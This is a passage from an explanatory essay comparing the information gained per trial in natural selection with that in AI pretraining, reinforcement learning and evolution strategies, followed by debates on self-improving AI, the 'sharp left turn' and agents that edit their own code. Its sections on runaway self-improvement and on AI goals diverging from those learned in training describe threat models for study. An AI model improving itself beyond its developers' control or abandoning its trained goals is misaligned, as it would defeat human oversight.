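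D = ∫ n·uⁿ⁻¹ log₂(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log₂(n) − 1.44(n − 1)/n bits.

This is the same quantity as C, the selection cost per parent, with answers in place of parents. For n = 16 it is 4 − 1.35 = 2.65 bits. A farmer who bred only from the top sixteenth of a large herd would get the full 4 bits. Picking the best of 16 random answers gets less because 36 per cent of the time none of the 16 is in the top sixteenth.

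| Answers scored (n) | Bits in the choice | Bits per answer scored |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 1.17 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 2.65 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 8.5 | 0.009 |

As with fecundity, the return grows logarithmically with n. Each scored answer contributes most when n is about 5, but still less than a quarter of a bit.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula, which researchers had long used as if it were exact, is only an upper limit. In their counterexample, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, one right and one wrong. Picking the right one is worth at most 1 bit, however many answers the model writes, but the formula's value grows without limit as the number of answers increases. The formula is accurate when the model is very unlikely to write the same answer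 twice and no two answers have the same score. A pass-or-fail score breaks the second condition, because all the correct answers tie. If half of a model's answers are correct, the best of 16 is worth just under 1 bit.

Beirami and colleagues also proved that the best of n answers beats a fresh answer from the same model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94 per cent for n = 16. But picking the best answer does not change the model, so the gain does not carry over to the next question, just as culling animals does not improve the next generation if their differences are not heritable. To keep the gain, developers have to train the model on the winning answers, as the makers of the language model Llama 2 did.

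### One score for seven billion parameters

Evolution strategies are a family of methods from the 1960s and 1970s that do change the parameters, using nothing but scores. The modern version repeats three steps:

1. Make several copies of the current network (the parent), adding a small random number to every parameter of each copy.
2. Score each copy on the task.
3. Move the parent by the average of the random changes, weighting each by how far its copy scored above or below the mean.

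Salimans, Ho and colleagues revived the approach at OpenAI in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017). With 1,440 parallel processes, they taught a simulated humanoid to walk in under 10 minutes. On most Atari video games they matched the established method A3C, but needed 3 to 10 times as much play. Each process had to send the others only one number, its score, because every process could regenerate the same random changes from a shared list of seeds.

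When each trial returns only one number, training a network with many parameters takes many trials. With d parameters, a random change has a length of about √d, in units of the typical change to one parameter, but its component along the direction of fastest improvement is about 1. For 7 billion parameters, √d is about 84,000, so nearly all of the change is irrelevant to the task. An engineer would need about 7 billion trials to learn how the score depends on each parameter separately. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) gives the variance of the noise in the estimate for an m by n matrix of parameters as mn + 1, which is about 16 million for a matrix with 4,000 rows and columns.

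Salimans and colleagues thought that the number of parameters might matter less than the difficulty of the problem. For example, duplicating every input to a simple model doubles the number of parameters without making the task harder. For years nobody knew whether this meant evolution strategies could train networks with billions of parameters.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, showed that it can when the network is already pretrained. They used evolution strategies to adjust all the parameters of several language models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Each step used only 30 copies of the model, whereas earlier work on far smaller networks had used a thousand or more. They also trained the models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely.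 A 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen 2.5, went from 31.2 to 66.8 per cent correct with evolution strategies and to 55.1 per cent with the better of two standard reinforcement learning methods. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model went from 8.1 to 61.2 per cent with evolution strategies and to 51.3 per cent with the better reinforcement learning method.

*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that using evolution strategies directly is ineffective and unstable at this scale, because a random change is almost at right angles to any useful direction. The paper is right about random changes, but Qiu and colleagues' results show that its conclusion is too strong.

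Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, investigated how 30 scores can be enough. They trained Qwen 2.5 on small Sudoku puzzles for 500 steps and compared all 30 copies with the parent at each step. Partway through, every copy was worse than its parent, yet the parent kept improving.

With billions of parameters, all the random changes have nearly the same length, so they do roughly the same general damage. The remaining differences between the copies' scores still show which changes point the right way. Averaging the changes preserves the useful component and shrinks the irrelevant one by a factor of √30. Even so, the parent moves about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one. Most of its movement therefore resembles neutral drift in Kimura's sense and does the model little harm.

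When Dailey and colleagues moved the parent a small step towards the best copy alone, it improved more slowly than with the average of all 30. This is rather like the difference between asexual and sexual populations, since the average combines what is useful in many copies. They also tried smaller random changes, which did produce copies better than the parent, but progress was slower because noise obscured the differences in score.

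The run used 15,000 scores. If each was the number of puzzles solved out of 800, it carried at most log₂(801), or 9.6 bits, and the whole run carried at most 145,000 bits, far too few to set 7 billion parameters individually. Fine-tuning evidently doesn't require setting each parameter individually, because pretraining has already done most of the optimisation.

Training from scratch gives a better idea of how much computing evolution strategies need. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining a small language model with evolution strategies alone, using up to 1,048,576 copies per step. The model needed 3.40 bits to encode each byte of new text, against 3.58 for a conventionally trained network of similar dimensions that used the same amount of text per step. But the largest population took about 180 times as many hours of computing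 as conventional training, and a population of two did much worse. The two networks also had different designs, so the small advantage may not come from the training method.

### What a gradient adds

Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent. An engineer defines a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is, and calculates how fast the loss would change as each parameter changes. These rates of change make up the gradient. The engineer then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

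Backpropagation makes it practical to calculate the slope for every parameter. It works backwards from the output through the calculations that produced it, applying the chain rule of calculus at each step. According to *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and the AI company Thinking Machines, running an input through a square matrix of N² parameters takes N² multiplications, and working backwards takes another 2N². An evaluation and the slopes for every parameter together therefore take three times as much computation as the evaluation alone. Measuring 7 billion slopes by changing one parameter at a time would take 7 billion extra evaluations.

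Natural selection has no equivalent of this. An equivalent would be for every death to come with a list showing how a slight change to each of the three billion bases in the animal's genome would have affected its survival. Engineers can produce such a list for a network's parameters because they know every operation between the parameters and the loss, and because the loss varies smoothly. No such calculation links a genome to the number of grandchildren. The engineers' list holds only for small changes to the parameters, so they have to recalculate it thousands of times.

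At 16 bits each, 7 billion slopes take up 112 billion bits. But anyone with the network and the training example can calculate the same slopes, so they contain no more information about the world than the example does. If the example is the next token in a sentence, and the model chooses among 100,000 tokens, the token supplies at most log₂(100,000), or 16.6 bits. The gradient's advantage is how well it uses those few bits.

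### How much text teaches

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord describes how this figure falls during pretraining. Once a model has learned how common each token is, the next token supplies about 11 bits. For most of pretraining he puts the figure at about 3 bits, because the model can predict much of the text from context. Thinking Machines give a typical loss of about 1 bit per token, depending on the model and the text.

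Neither figure measures how much the model learns, because much of any text is unpredictable. In *bits per sample*, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, gives the example of a sentence that begins "Bob's favorite color is". The next word may be a surprise, but it teaches the model nothing that would help it predict the favorite color of a different Bob.

Prequential code length is a measure that separates learning from surprise. Suppose two people have identical untrained networks and one wants to send the other a long text. The sender encodes the first token using the network's predictions, which takes −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability the network gave that token. Both then train their networks on the token in the same way and move on to the next. The total number of bits sent is the sum of the losses during one pass through the text, or the area under the training curve.

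If the text has a billion tokens, and the loss averages 3.5 bits per token over the pass and ends at 3, the message takes 3.5 billion bits. It would have taken about 3 billion if both ends had had the finished network from the start. The difference of 500 million bits, or half a bit per token, is what the network learned about predicting such text. Thinking Machines use the whole area under the loss curve as an upper limit on the bits needed to memorise a training set, and point out that learning its general patterns should take fewer.

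### What a model can store

The number of parameters also limits how many bits a network can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters. Some of the training data were random sequences, which have no patterns and can be predicted only by storing them. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. On real text, the models memorised until they were full and only then began to generalise.

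Other methods give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of 2 bits per parameter by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who used invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter for small networks learning random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that engineers train while keeping the model's original parameters fixed. One adapter stored 2 bits per parameter and may have had room for more.

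These measurements weaken a check Ord made on his figure of 3 bits per token. He assumed that GPT-4 had about a trillion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens of text. At about 30 bits per parameter, that gave 3 bits of capacity per token, which seemed to match. But 30 bits is roughly the space a parameter takes up in computer memory. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could have kept only 0.36 bits per token. Its total capacity would still be 3.6 trillion bits, 600 times what the human genome's three billion bases could hold.

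### Pass or fail

Reinforcement learning resembles natural selection more closely than pretraining does. A model attempts a task, such as a mathematical problem, and a program checks the final answer. The usual methods, called policy gradients, then raise the probability of every token in the attempts that scored above average and lower the probability of those in the other attempts. Patel uses terms from genetics to describe the result, saying that a successful habit grows in frequency until it reaches fixation.

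A pass-or-fail result carries at most 1 bit, and it carries less when the outcome is easy to foresee. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information per attempt is

−p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Patel compared this with simply telling the model the right answer, which is worth −log₂(p) bits.

| Success rate | Bits from the right answer | Bits from pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
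| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The top row describes an untrained model that guesses among 100,000 tokens. Being told the right token gives it about 90,000 times as much information as being told only whether its guess was right. A fish species in which one young in 1,000 survives is much like the model in the second row. Selection provides 10 bits per survivor, but only about 0.01 bits per young fish.

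The attempts are also long. Ord assumes that a hard reasoning problem takes at least 10,000 tokens, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token, and that a task that would take a person an hour or more takes about a million tokens. He concludes that reinforcement learning provides between a thousand and a million times less information than pretraining for the same amount of compute. He adds that the bit counts are upper limits, that a model may not absorb all the available information, and that some bits are much more valuable than others.

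Thinking Machines gave a more formal version of the argument. In a policy gradient, the update from one attempt is a direction multiplied by a number. The direction is the change that would make the attempt more likely, which depends only on the attempt and the current parameters. The number is how far the attempt scored above or below average. The reward affects the update only through this number, so the update cannot contain more information about what earns rewards than the number does. If a model never succeeds, the number is always zero and the model learns nothing.

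They used LoRA to test what this implies for storage. LoRA adds an adapter, the product of two thin matrices, to each matrix of the original model. At its smallest setting, it gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 3 million new parameters. Training on about 10,000 mathematical problems with 32 attempts at each supplied at most 320,000 bits, well within what the adapter could store. Training only the adapter worked as well as training all 8 billion parameters. When they trained models to imitate written examples instead, small adapters fell behind once the data exceeded their capacity. They also calculated that R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned from 5.3 million attempts, which supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or less than a megabyte.

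### Twenty-six bytes

An adapter with 3 million parameters has about ten times the capacity that the argument requires, so it is a lenient test. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested far fewer parameters. The researchers fixed random matrices in advance and trained only the few numbers that determine how to mix them into the model. With 13 such numbers, or 26 bytes, Qwen 2.5 reached 91 per cent on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. When it learned by imitating written solutions instead, it reached only 83 per cent with the same number of parameters.

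How much the 26 bytes achieved depends on the starting point, which the paper gives as 76 per cent in the text and 88.2 per cent in a table. The gain was therefore either 15 points or less than 4. The average over six mathematical tests is more informative:

| Parameters trained | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3% |
| 13 | 50.1% |
| 196 | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% |

Thirteen parameters gave two thirds of the full improvement, though the first and last scores come from another team's experiments.

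Training on GSM8K used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem in each of three passes. That makes 90,000 attempts, which gave at most 90,000 bits. The 13 numbers in the final update take up 208 bits, so the update kept at most one bit for every 430 attempts. An update this small cannot have memorised the answers. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses updates as small as one number to prove limits on how much worse a model can do on new problems than on its training problems.

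A model can't learn mathematics from nothing in 208 bits. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that the model already contained the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as longer answers. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters, which fits that explanation. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. The experiments covered only mathematics.

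*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a reply to Ord and Patel that calls itself speculative, accepts their counts but disputes the conclusions they draw from them. Reinforcement learning can noticeably improve a model in ten steps, which at R1-Zero's 512 attempts per step supply at most 5,120 bits. The essay's explanation is that all of those bits concern success at the task, while most of the bits in a text do not. It also reports that training models to imitate their own successful answers works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation supplies information at every token and should work much better if only the number of bits mattered.

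The essay agrees with Patel that reinforcement learning works only on a model that already succeeds fairly often, and that it could not teach language from scratch. Ord also expects the gains from reinforcement learning to be narrower. Pretraining improves a model at thousands of things its developers never considered, whereas the few bits that reinforcement learning provides about chosen tasks should mainly improve the model at those tasks.

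### Denser feedback

The limit of one bit per attempt comes from pass-or-fail scoring and policy gradients, so developers may be able to get more. The simplest way is to give partial credit, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. Developers could also score the steps of an attempt as well as its result, though Patel notes that DeepSeek found this difficult. Thinking Machines mention methods in which the model also learns to predict what it will observe, which could yield far more bits per attempt. Patel makes the same point about people, noting that an entrepreneur learns very little of what she knows from the single fact that her last company failed.

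Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, examined how finer scores affect evolution strategies. Earlier researchers had succeeded with one random change per step when the score was the probability the model gave to the right answer, but had often needed about 30 with right-or-wrong scoring. One reason is that two copies of a model often get the same number of questions right, and a tie provides no information. Cho and Han derived a formula for how often ties happen, and its error averaged 0.02 over 12 test conditions.

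Cho and Han attribute much of the difference to how researchers standardise scores. With only two copies, standardising turns any difference between their scores into +1 and −1, so a lucky answer to one question changes the parent as much as a decisive win does. They conclude that small populations can fail for this reason even when the scores contain enough information, at least in models that are already capable.

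### Four kinds of trial

The table compares two living populations with two kinds of training.

| | One trial | Bits per trial | Trials per day | What the bits are about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal | A life | up to 0.07 | 3 | Leaving offspring in current conditions |
| Bacterium | A new cell in Lenski's flask | about a billionth | 500 million | Growing fast on a little glucose |
| Pretraining | One token | 0.4 | 100 billion | What people write next |
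| Reinforcement learning | One scored attempt | up to 1; 0.011 at 1 success in 1,000 | 500,000 | Success at the chosen tasks |

The mammal has 10,000 breeding adults, four births per pair, a generation of 20 years and the median C of the wild populations that Bonnet and colleagues studied. Its figure is an upper limit from the kNC bound. The bacterial figure is the 0.05 to 0.11 bits that Lenski's populations gained per generation, by Kimura's measure, divided by the number of new cells. It is so low because the bacteria are asexual. The pretraining row uses Ord's figures for GPT-4, a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter and an assumed run of 100 days. The last row spreads R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts over an assumed ten days. The measures differ somewhat from row to row, so only large differences between rows are meaningful.

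A mammal's life and a pass-or-fail attempt supply broadly similar amounts of information, at most 1 bit each if mammals have four births per pair. The mammal gains at most about 0.2 bits per day and the reinforcement learning run up to 500,000, mainly because the run makes nearly 200,000 times as many trials. If the model succeeded at only one attempt in 1,000, reinforcement learning would supply about 6,000 bits per day, so developers first pretrain a model until it succeeds reasonably often. Pretraining stores about 36 billion bits per day, but many of them concern minor details. Ord's example is the wording of hasty comments on discussion boards.

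## 2008 to 2026: evolution compared with designers and self-improving AI

Whether a trial is worth running depends on how the candidate was chosen, though how much can be learned from it depends on the result. Mutation changes genomes at random, whereas an engineer decides what to build next and can discard most bad ideas before building anything. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued from this contrast that an AI able to redesign itself could outpace both evolution and human engineers. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed in a long public debate, which later became a book by the two of them.

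### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure that applies to any process that improves things. Rank all possible outcomes from best to worst, and count those at least as good as the one the process achieved. Then

optimisation power = log₂(all possible outcomes / outcomes at least as good).

In the model with 1,000 good-or-bad sites, the average genome has 625 good sites after ten generations of free mixing. About one random genome in 800 trillion has at least that many, so selection has achieved about 50 bits of optimisation.

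The measure doesn't include the resources used to reach a result. A reader of the post objected that it doesn't count the number of trials, or how many of them have to happen one after another. To reach 50 bits, random guessing would need about 800 trillion genomes, while a population of 1,000 with 2,000 young per generation needs 20,000 births over those ten generations. Yudkowsky himself suggested measuring intelligence by dividing optimisation power by the resources used.

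Another reader compared two landscapes of the same size, one with a single hill and one with many. If equally few points in each landscape are as high as its highest point, reaching the highest point counts as the same number of bits in both. A climber who always walks uphill will reach the top of the single hill, but will usually get stuck on a minor peak in the other landscape.

Bits also don't measure how good the result is. Choosing the best of 1,024 bridge designs takes 10 bits, whether that design carries 1 per cent more weight than the average one or ten times as much. Comparing evolution with engineering in bits therefore requires using the same set of possibilities and the same ranking for both, and nobody has found a common set for animals and machines.

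### What designers can do

Yudkowsky (2013) calculated how slowly selection spreads one improvement in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. A new mutation with advantage s has a chance of about 2s of reaching fixation, and if it does, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage takes 875 generations. He asked readers to imagine that every 2 per cent improvement to car engines since the Model T had needed a thousand generations to spread, and had only a 4 per cent chance of spreading at all.

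The comparison is a little unfair, because many sweeps can happen at once. Weissman and Barton's ceiling for a human-sized genetic map is over 17 sweeps per generation. But parallel sweeps don't help when one improvement depends on another. If allele B is useful only to animals that have allele A, selection cannot favour B much until A is common. If allele C needs both, selection cannot favour it much until both are common. Perhaps 300,000 generations separate us from our common ancestor with chimpanzees. At 875 generations per step, that allows only about 340 steps in strict sequence, though the steps can overlap somewhat.

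Yudkowsky used this to explain why human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains, even if selection on brains became much more intense. Worden had reached a similar conclusion from his limit of a few bits per generation. Yudkowsky's version is stronger because it doesn't need a general limit on information. Selection could spread even hundreds of bits per generation over thousands of unrelated improvements.

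Designers can avoid much of this waiting by changing matching parts together. In evolution, at one copying error per 100 million bases, two particular changes occur together in about one new genome in 10¹⁶.

Designers can also imagine a finished design and correct it before any part exists. Yudkowsky's example is the freely rotating wheel. Evolution has produced it only a handful of times, most notably in ATP synthase, a molecule that makes the cell's fuel. Half a wheel is useless to an animal, and selection cannot favour a change that makes a body worse now, even if it would lead to a better one later. Small populations do sometimes pass through worse intermediate forms by genetic drift, but drift is random and isn't directed towards the better design.

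Engineers also reuse ideas more freely than evolution does. They can copy a competitor's bearing, whereas a bat cannot acquire feathers from birds. Evolution does reuse parts within a lineage, though. Phil Goetz notes in *Information theory and FOOM* (2009) that most newly discovered genes code for proteins that combine known modules in a different order.

Designers still need experiments, because somebody had to learn which bearings fail before anyone could reject a bad one by thinking. Yudkowsky accepts that a very fast AI would spend time waiting for results, and compares it to a high-speed civilisation in a box with slow internet access. He also thinks human science gains much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. He considers whether this is because discoveries build on earlier ones, so that science too has to proceed in sequence. If so, adding AI researchers in parallel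 would run into the same difficulty. He prefers to blame bureaucracy and slow communication, which AI systems might avoid by copying skills directly between them, but admits that the sociology of science is not his field.

### Improving the search itself

In *Optimization and the Singularity* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that selection makes better organisms but has rarely improved the way selection works. Sex is the main exception. In MacKay's model with 100 million sites, three quarters of them good, an asexual population gains half a good site per generation and a sexual one about 2,700. But this faster evolution did not lead to a mechanism better than sex. People have invented writing and the scientific method but cannot redesign their own brains.

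An AI that can do AI research might improve its own program, then use the better program to make the next improvement. Whether this becomes a runaway process depends on how much further improvement each round makes possible. Yudkowsky illustrates the point with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. If this average had been slightly below 1, the reaction would have died out.

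For self-improving AI, he describes three possibilities:

- **k below 1.** Returns shrink quickly. If 1,000 units of thinking yield only the logarithm of 1,000, the first round adds 6.908 units. Reinvesting them makes the next return 6.915, and after that it hardly changes.
- **k slightly above 1.** AI gradually speeds up economic growth, as many systems contribute a little each. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
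- **k well above 1.** One system improves itself faster than the world around it can react.

Yudkowsky favours the last, partly because of the fossil record. The step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans about 1.8 million, so he infers that better brains were not becoming much harder to find. He acknowledges that selection on intelligence may have intensified, which would hide rising difficulty, but answers that mutations would hardly have spread if each had brought a much smaller advantage than the last. However, in a population of 10,000, drift outweighs selection only when the advantage is below about 0.01 per cent, so the typical advantage could have fallen from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent without stopping progress. Selection can also act on thousands of existing alleles at once. The fossils therefore fit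 his view but do not rule out diminishing returns.

He also expected that whatever was easy for evolution would be easier for engineers. If they took 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished to see the last step to human level take another 90. Developers have never tested this, because AI did not pass through a *Homo erectus* stage. Language models learned from human writing, and could solve university mathematics problems before robots could reliably tidy a kitchen.

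Goetz's argument for very fast progress starts by comparing the growth of genetic information with the growth of intelligence over evolutionary time. He estimates that evolution gained most of its information early, since about 64 per cent of protein domains, the modules from which proteins are built, evolved more than 2 billion years ago. Nearly all of the intelligence appeared late. Half the information in human DNA would be enough to build a bacterium at best, while 95 to 99 per cent would be enough to build a chimpanzee.

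Science, unlike evolution, gets falling returns from information. Goetz reports that the numbers of papers and scientists double every 10 to 15 years, but the number of important discoveries doubles only every 50 to 100. With doubling times of 15 and 75 years, papers would multiply about a thousandfold over 150 years and important discoveries only fourfold. Goetz concluded that if an AI could use information as evolution does, with rising returns, it could discover vastly more from existing data than people have.

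He acknowledged that the weak point in his argument was the assumption that getting knowledge out of data is like getting intelligence out of a genome. There is little reason to believe this. A commenter also doubted that nearly all of a genome's information is in its protein domains, and later measurements support that doubt. Rands and colleagues estimate that at most an eighth of the human DNA that selection preserves codes for proteins. Much of what separates us from bacteria may be in the rest, which evolved later, so the first of his curves is unreliable too.

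### A small genome and a large brain

A genome can produce far more ability than its size suggests, because brains learn. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the calculation in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019). A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Naming the target of one connection takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so a full wiring diagram would take

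10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

The human genome holds at most 6 billion bits, about 600,000 times too few to specify every connection in the brain. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, which would take fewer than 60,000 bits to specify, and its genome could easily hold that many.

The human genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain instead of a list of connections. A foal walks within hours of birth, and most animals depend heavily on behaviour they never had to learn. In Zador's view, evolution has found wiring rules that make the right things easy to learn, so training an artificial network from scratch corresponds to evolution and childhood together.

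Bits of selection are therefore a poor guide to the resulting abilities. A few mutations that let brain cells divide for longer could enlarge the whole cortex, and each new cell would then learn from experience. Similarly, the program that defines a language model's network and training may be a few thousand lines long, while the trained parameters can store trillions of bits.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting, tried to put evolution's work in units of computing in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She estimated how much computation all nervous systems have ever done. There are about 10²¹ nematode worms, each performing the equivalent of about 10⁴ arithmetic operations per second, which makes 10²⁵. Animals with larger brains are so much rarer that they don't change the order of magnitude. Nervous systems have existed for about 600 million years, or roughly 10¹⁶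 seconds, so the total is

10²⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations.

Cotra used this as a high estimate of the computation it might take to train an AI that transforms the economy, and gave it a tenth of the weight in her forecast. Outside estimates put the largest training runs of 2026 at around 10²⁷ operations, a hundred trillion times fewer. Models of that size already do a good deal of expert work, so engineers evidently did not need to repeat evolution's search. But they did benefit from its results, because evolved brains designed the networks and wrote the text the models learn from. The gap therefore reflects both the inefficiency of selection and the computation saved by starting from what an earlier search found.

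### Was the human leap a one-off?

Human abilities grew enormously within the last 100,000 years, while our genes changed little. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took this as a warning about AI. Selection had favoured only genes that leave more copies, and for a long time human behaviour served that end. People then learned to solve problems no ancestor had faced, such as reaching the moon, but they did not adopt leaving more descendants as their goal, and many use contraception. Soares expects AI to go through a similar "sharp left turn", in which its skills suddenly work far beyond training but the good behaviour it learned in training does not carry over.

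Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, replied in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the human leap had a cause that AI training does not share. Selection adjusts the gene pool once per generation, or about every 20 years, while a brain adjusts itself all day. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned died with it. Once people could pass on what they knew, learning could accumulate across generations. Pope argued that the removal of this single bottleneck explains the leap.

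AI developers have no such bottleneck to remove. Training changes the same parameters that hold the model's skills, and developers can reuse all the text, code and methods from one model when they train the next. Pope accepted that sudden progress could come by other routes, such as AI systems that contribute to AI research or seek out their own training data. But he did not think evolution was evidence for what would happen to those systems' goals.

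Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, answered later in 2023 that these routes are forms of the jump that people fear, so the conclusion is less reassuring than the title. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) that human societies produced science without a teacher, while language models had mostly absorbed knowledge that people had already worked out. A system that kept making discoveries and retaining them would be doing something that ordinary training on human text does not do, and its goals could change as it learned.

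Jacob Cannell disputed Soares's premise in *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023). He argued that humans have so far been an extraordinary success by the standard of natural selection, since there are over 8 billion people.

Pope is right about the difference in speed. Evolution takes 20 years to change a gene pool slightly, and gradient descent has no comparable delay. His argument is weaker for systems that learn while they work. An agent can run experiments for days, keep notes and improve its approach, but the notes and improvements are lost when the task ends unless someone saves them or trains the next model on them. This loss is a smaller version of the gap Pope described, and developers are closing it.

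### When a language model proposes the mutations

Some programs now combine evolution with a designer. A language model reads a piece of code and proposes a change, an automatic test scores the result, and the program keeps the best versions as parents for further changes. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that such a system had found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The best general method since 1969 had needed 49.

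Most of the optimisation comes from the model's proposals, whereas blind mutation would need many more trials to find an equally good change. Suppose that only one in a trillion random changes to a program is as good as the one the system found after 1,000 proposals. That change is worth about 40 bits by Yudkowsky's measure. Choosing one of 1,000 candidates supplies at most 10 of those bits, so the other 30 or so came from proposing better candidates.

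The number of trials has fallen steeply as the models have improved. FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system of this kind, used millions of proposals from a small model, whereas AlphaEvolve's developers found that thousands were enough. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) used about 150 proposals to improve on the best known way to fit 26 circles into a square. These were different problems, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Selection still matters, since AlphaEvolve did worse in tests when its developers switched off the evolutionary part.

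AlphaEvolve also helped improve the models it runs on. It sped up one important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent, which cut their total training time by 1 per cent. This is recursion in Yudkowsky's sense, but at 1 per cent per round the gains would accumulate slowly.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues went further in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), with a coding agent that edits its own code. After 80 rounds, its score on a standard set of software repairs rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Versions that could not improve the part doing the editing made less progress, so in this case improving the agent did help it find better improvements. But the agent rewrote only its tools and working methods, not the language model inside it, and improvements to tools and methods probably run out sooner than improvements to the model.

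### Getting more from each experiment

AI research is harder to score than matrix multiplication. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much computing a researcher needs for experiments to reach a given result, which is close to optimisation per cycle. It gave models eight open-ended problems, such as choosing data to train a language model on. The model under test could only describe experiments and interpret results. A separate, fixed AI agent wrote and ran the code, so that coding skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt had 40 hours on one powerful chip, an Nvidia H100.

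Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best attempt on each problem became the standard. If a model reached that attempt's final score in 20 hours instead of 40, its multiplier was 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. Since December 2025 the best multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

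The quality of the final result has improved much more slowly. When models can use the full 40 hours, their scores relative to the experts have doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. So models are rapidly getting better at reaching a good solution with few experiments, but are improving more slowly at finding solutions that nobody else would reach.

Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model compare 540 of the submitted solutions with the published literature. It found many new combinations and some modifications of known methods, but no solution with a new component. A check of about 1,600 experiments from the best runs also found none. The experts' submissions contained no new components either, so this does not show that people would have done better on these problems.

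They also tested whether models can replace an experiment with a prediction, the modern form of Yudkowsky's point about imagination. The models read a description of an experiment and earlier results from the same run, then predicted the experiment's score. Predicting that the last score will repeat gives an error of 0.608, and chance variation alone gives about 0.211. The best models have closed half of that gap, and if the trend continues, they will close 90 per cent of it by about October 2030. When Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking between experiments, it often wrote down predictions in advance and its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, but the increase was within the margin of error.

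The problems were easy to score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, as in much real research, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. However, the experts it was compared with had known the method, and four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. Models also handled random variation badly. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while one leading model rarely repeated a run.

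Other tests point to the same weakness in judgement:

- Anthropic asked models to choose between pairs of research proposals on AI safety. They agreed with experienced researchers about 60 per cent of the time, against 77 per cent for other human researchers and 50 per cent for guessing.
- Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had models propose research from the literature up to 2025 and compared over 90,000 proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. (A good idea that no scientist happened to pursue would count against them, though.)
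- METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, asked models to design new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), its staff did not find a single one useful.

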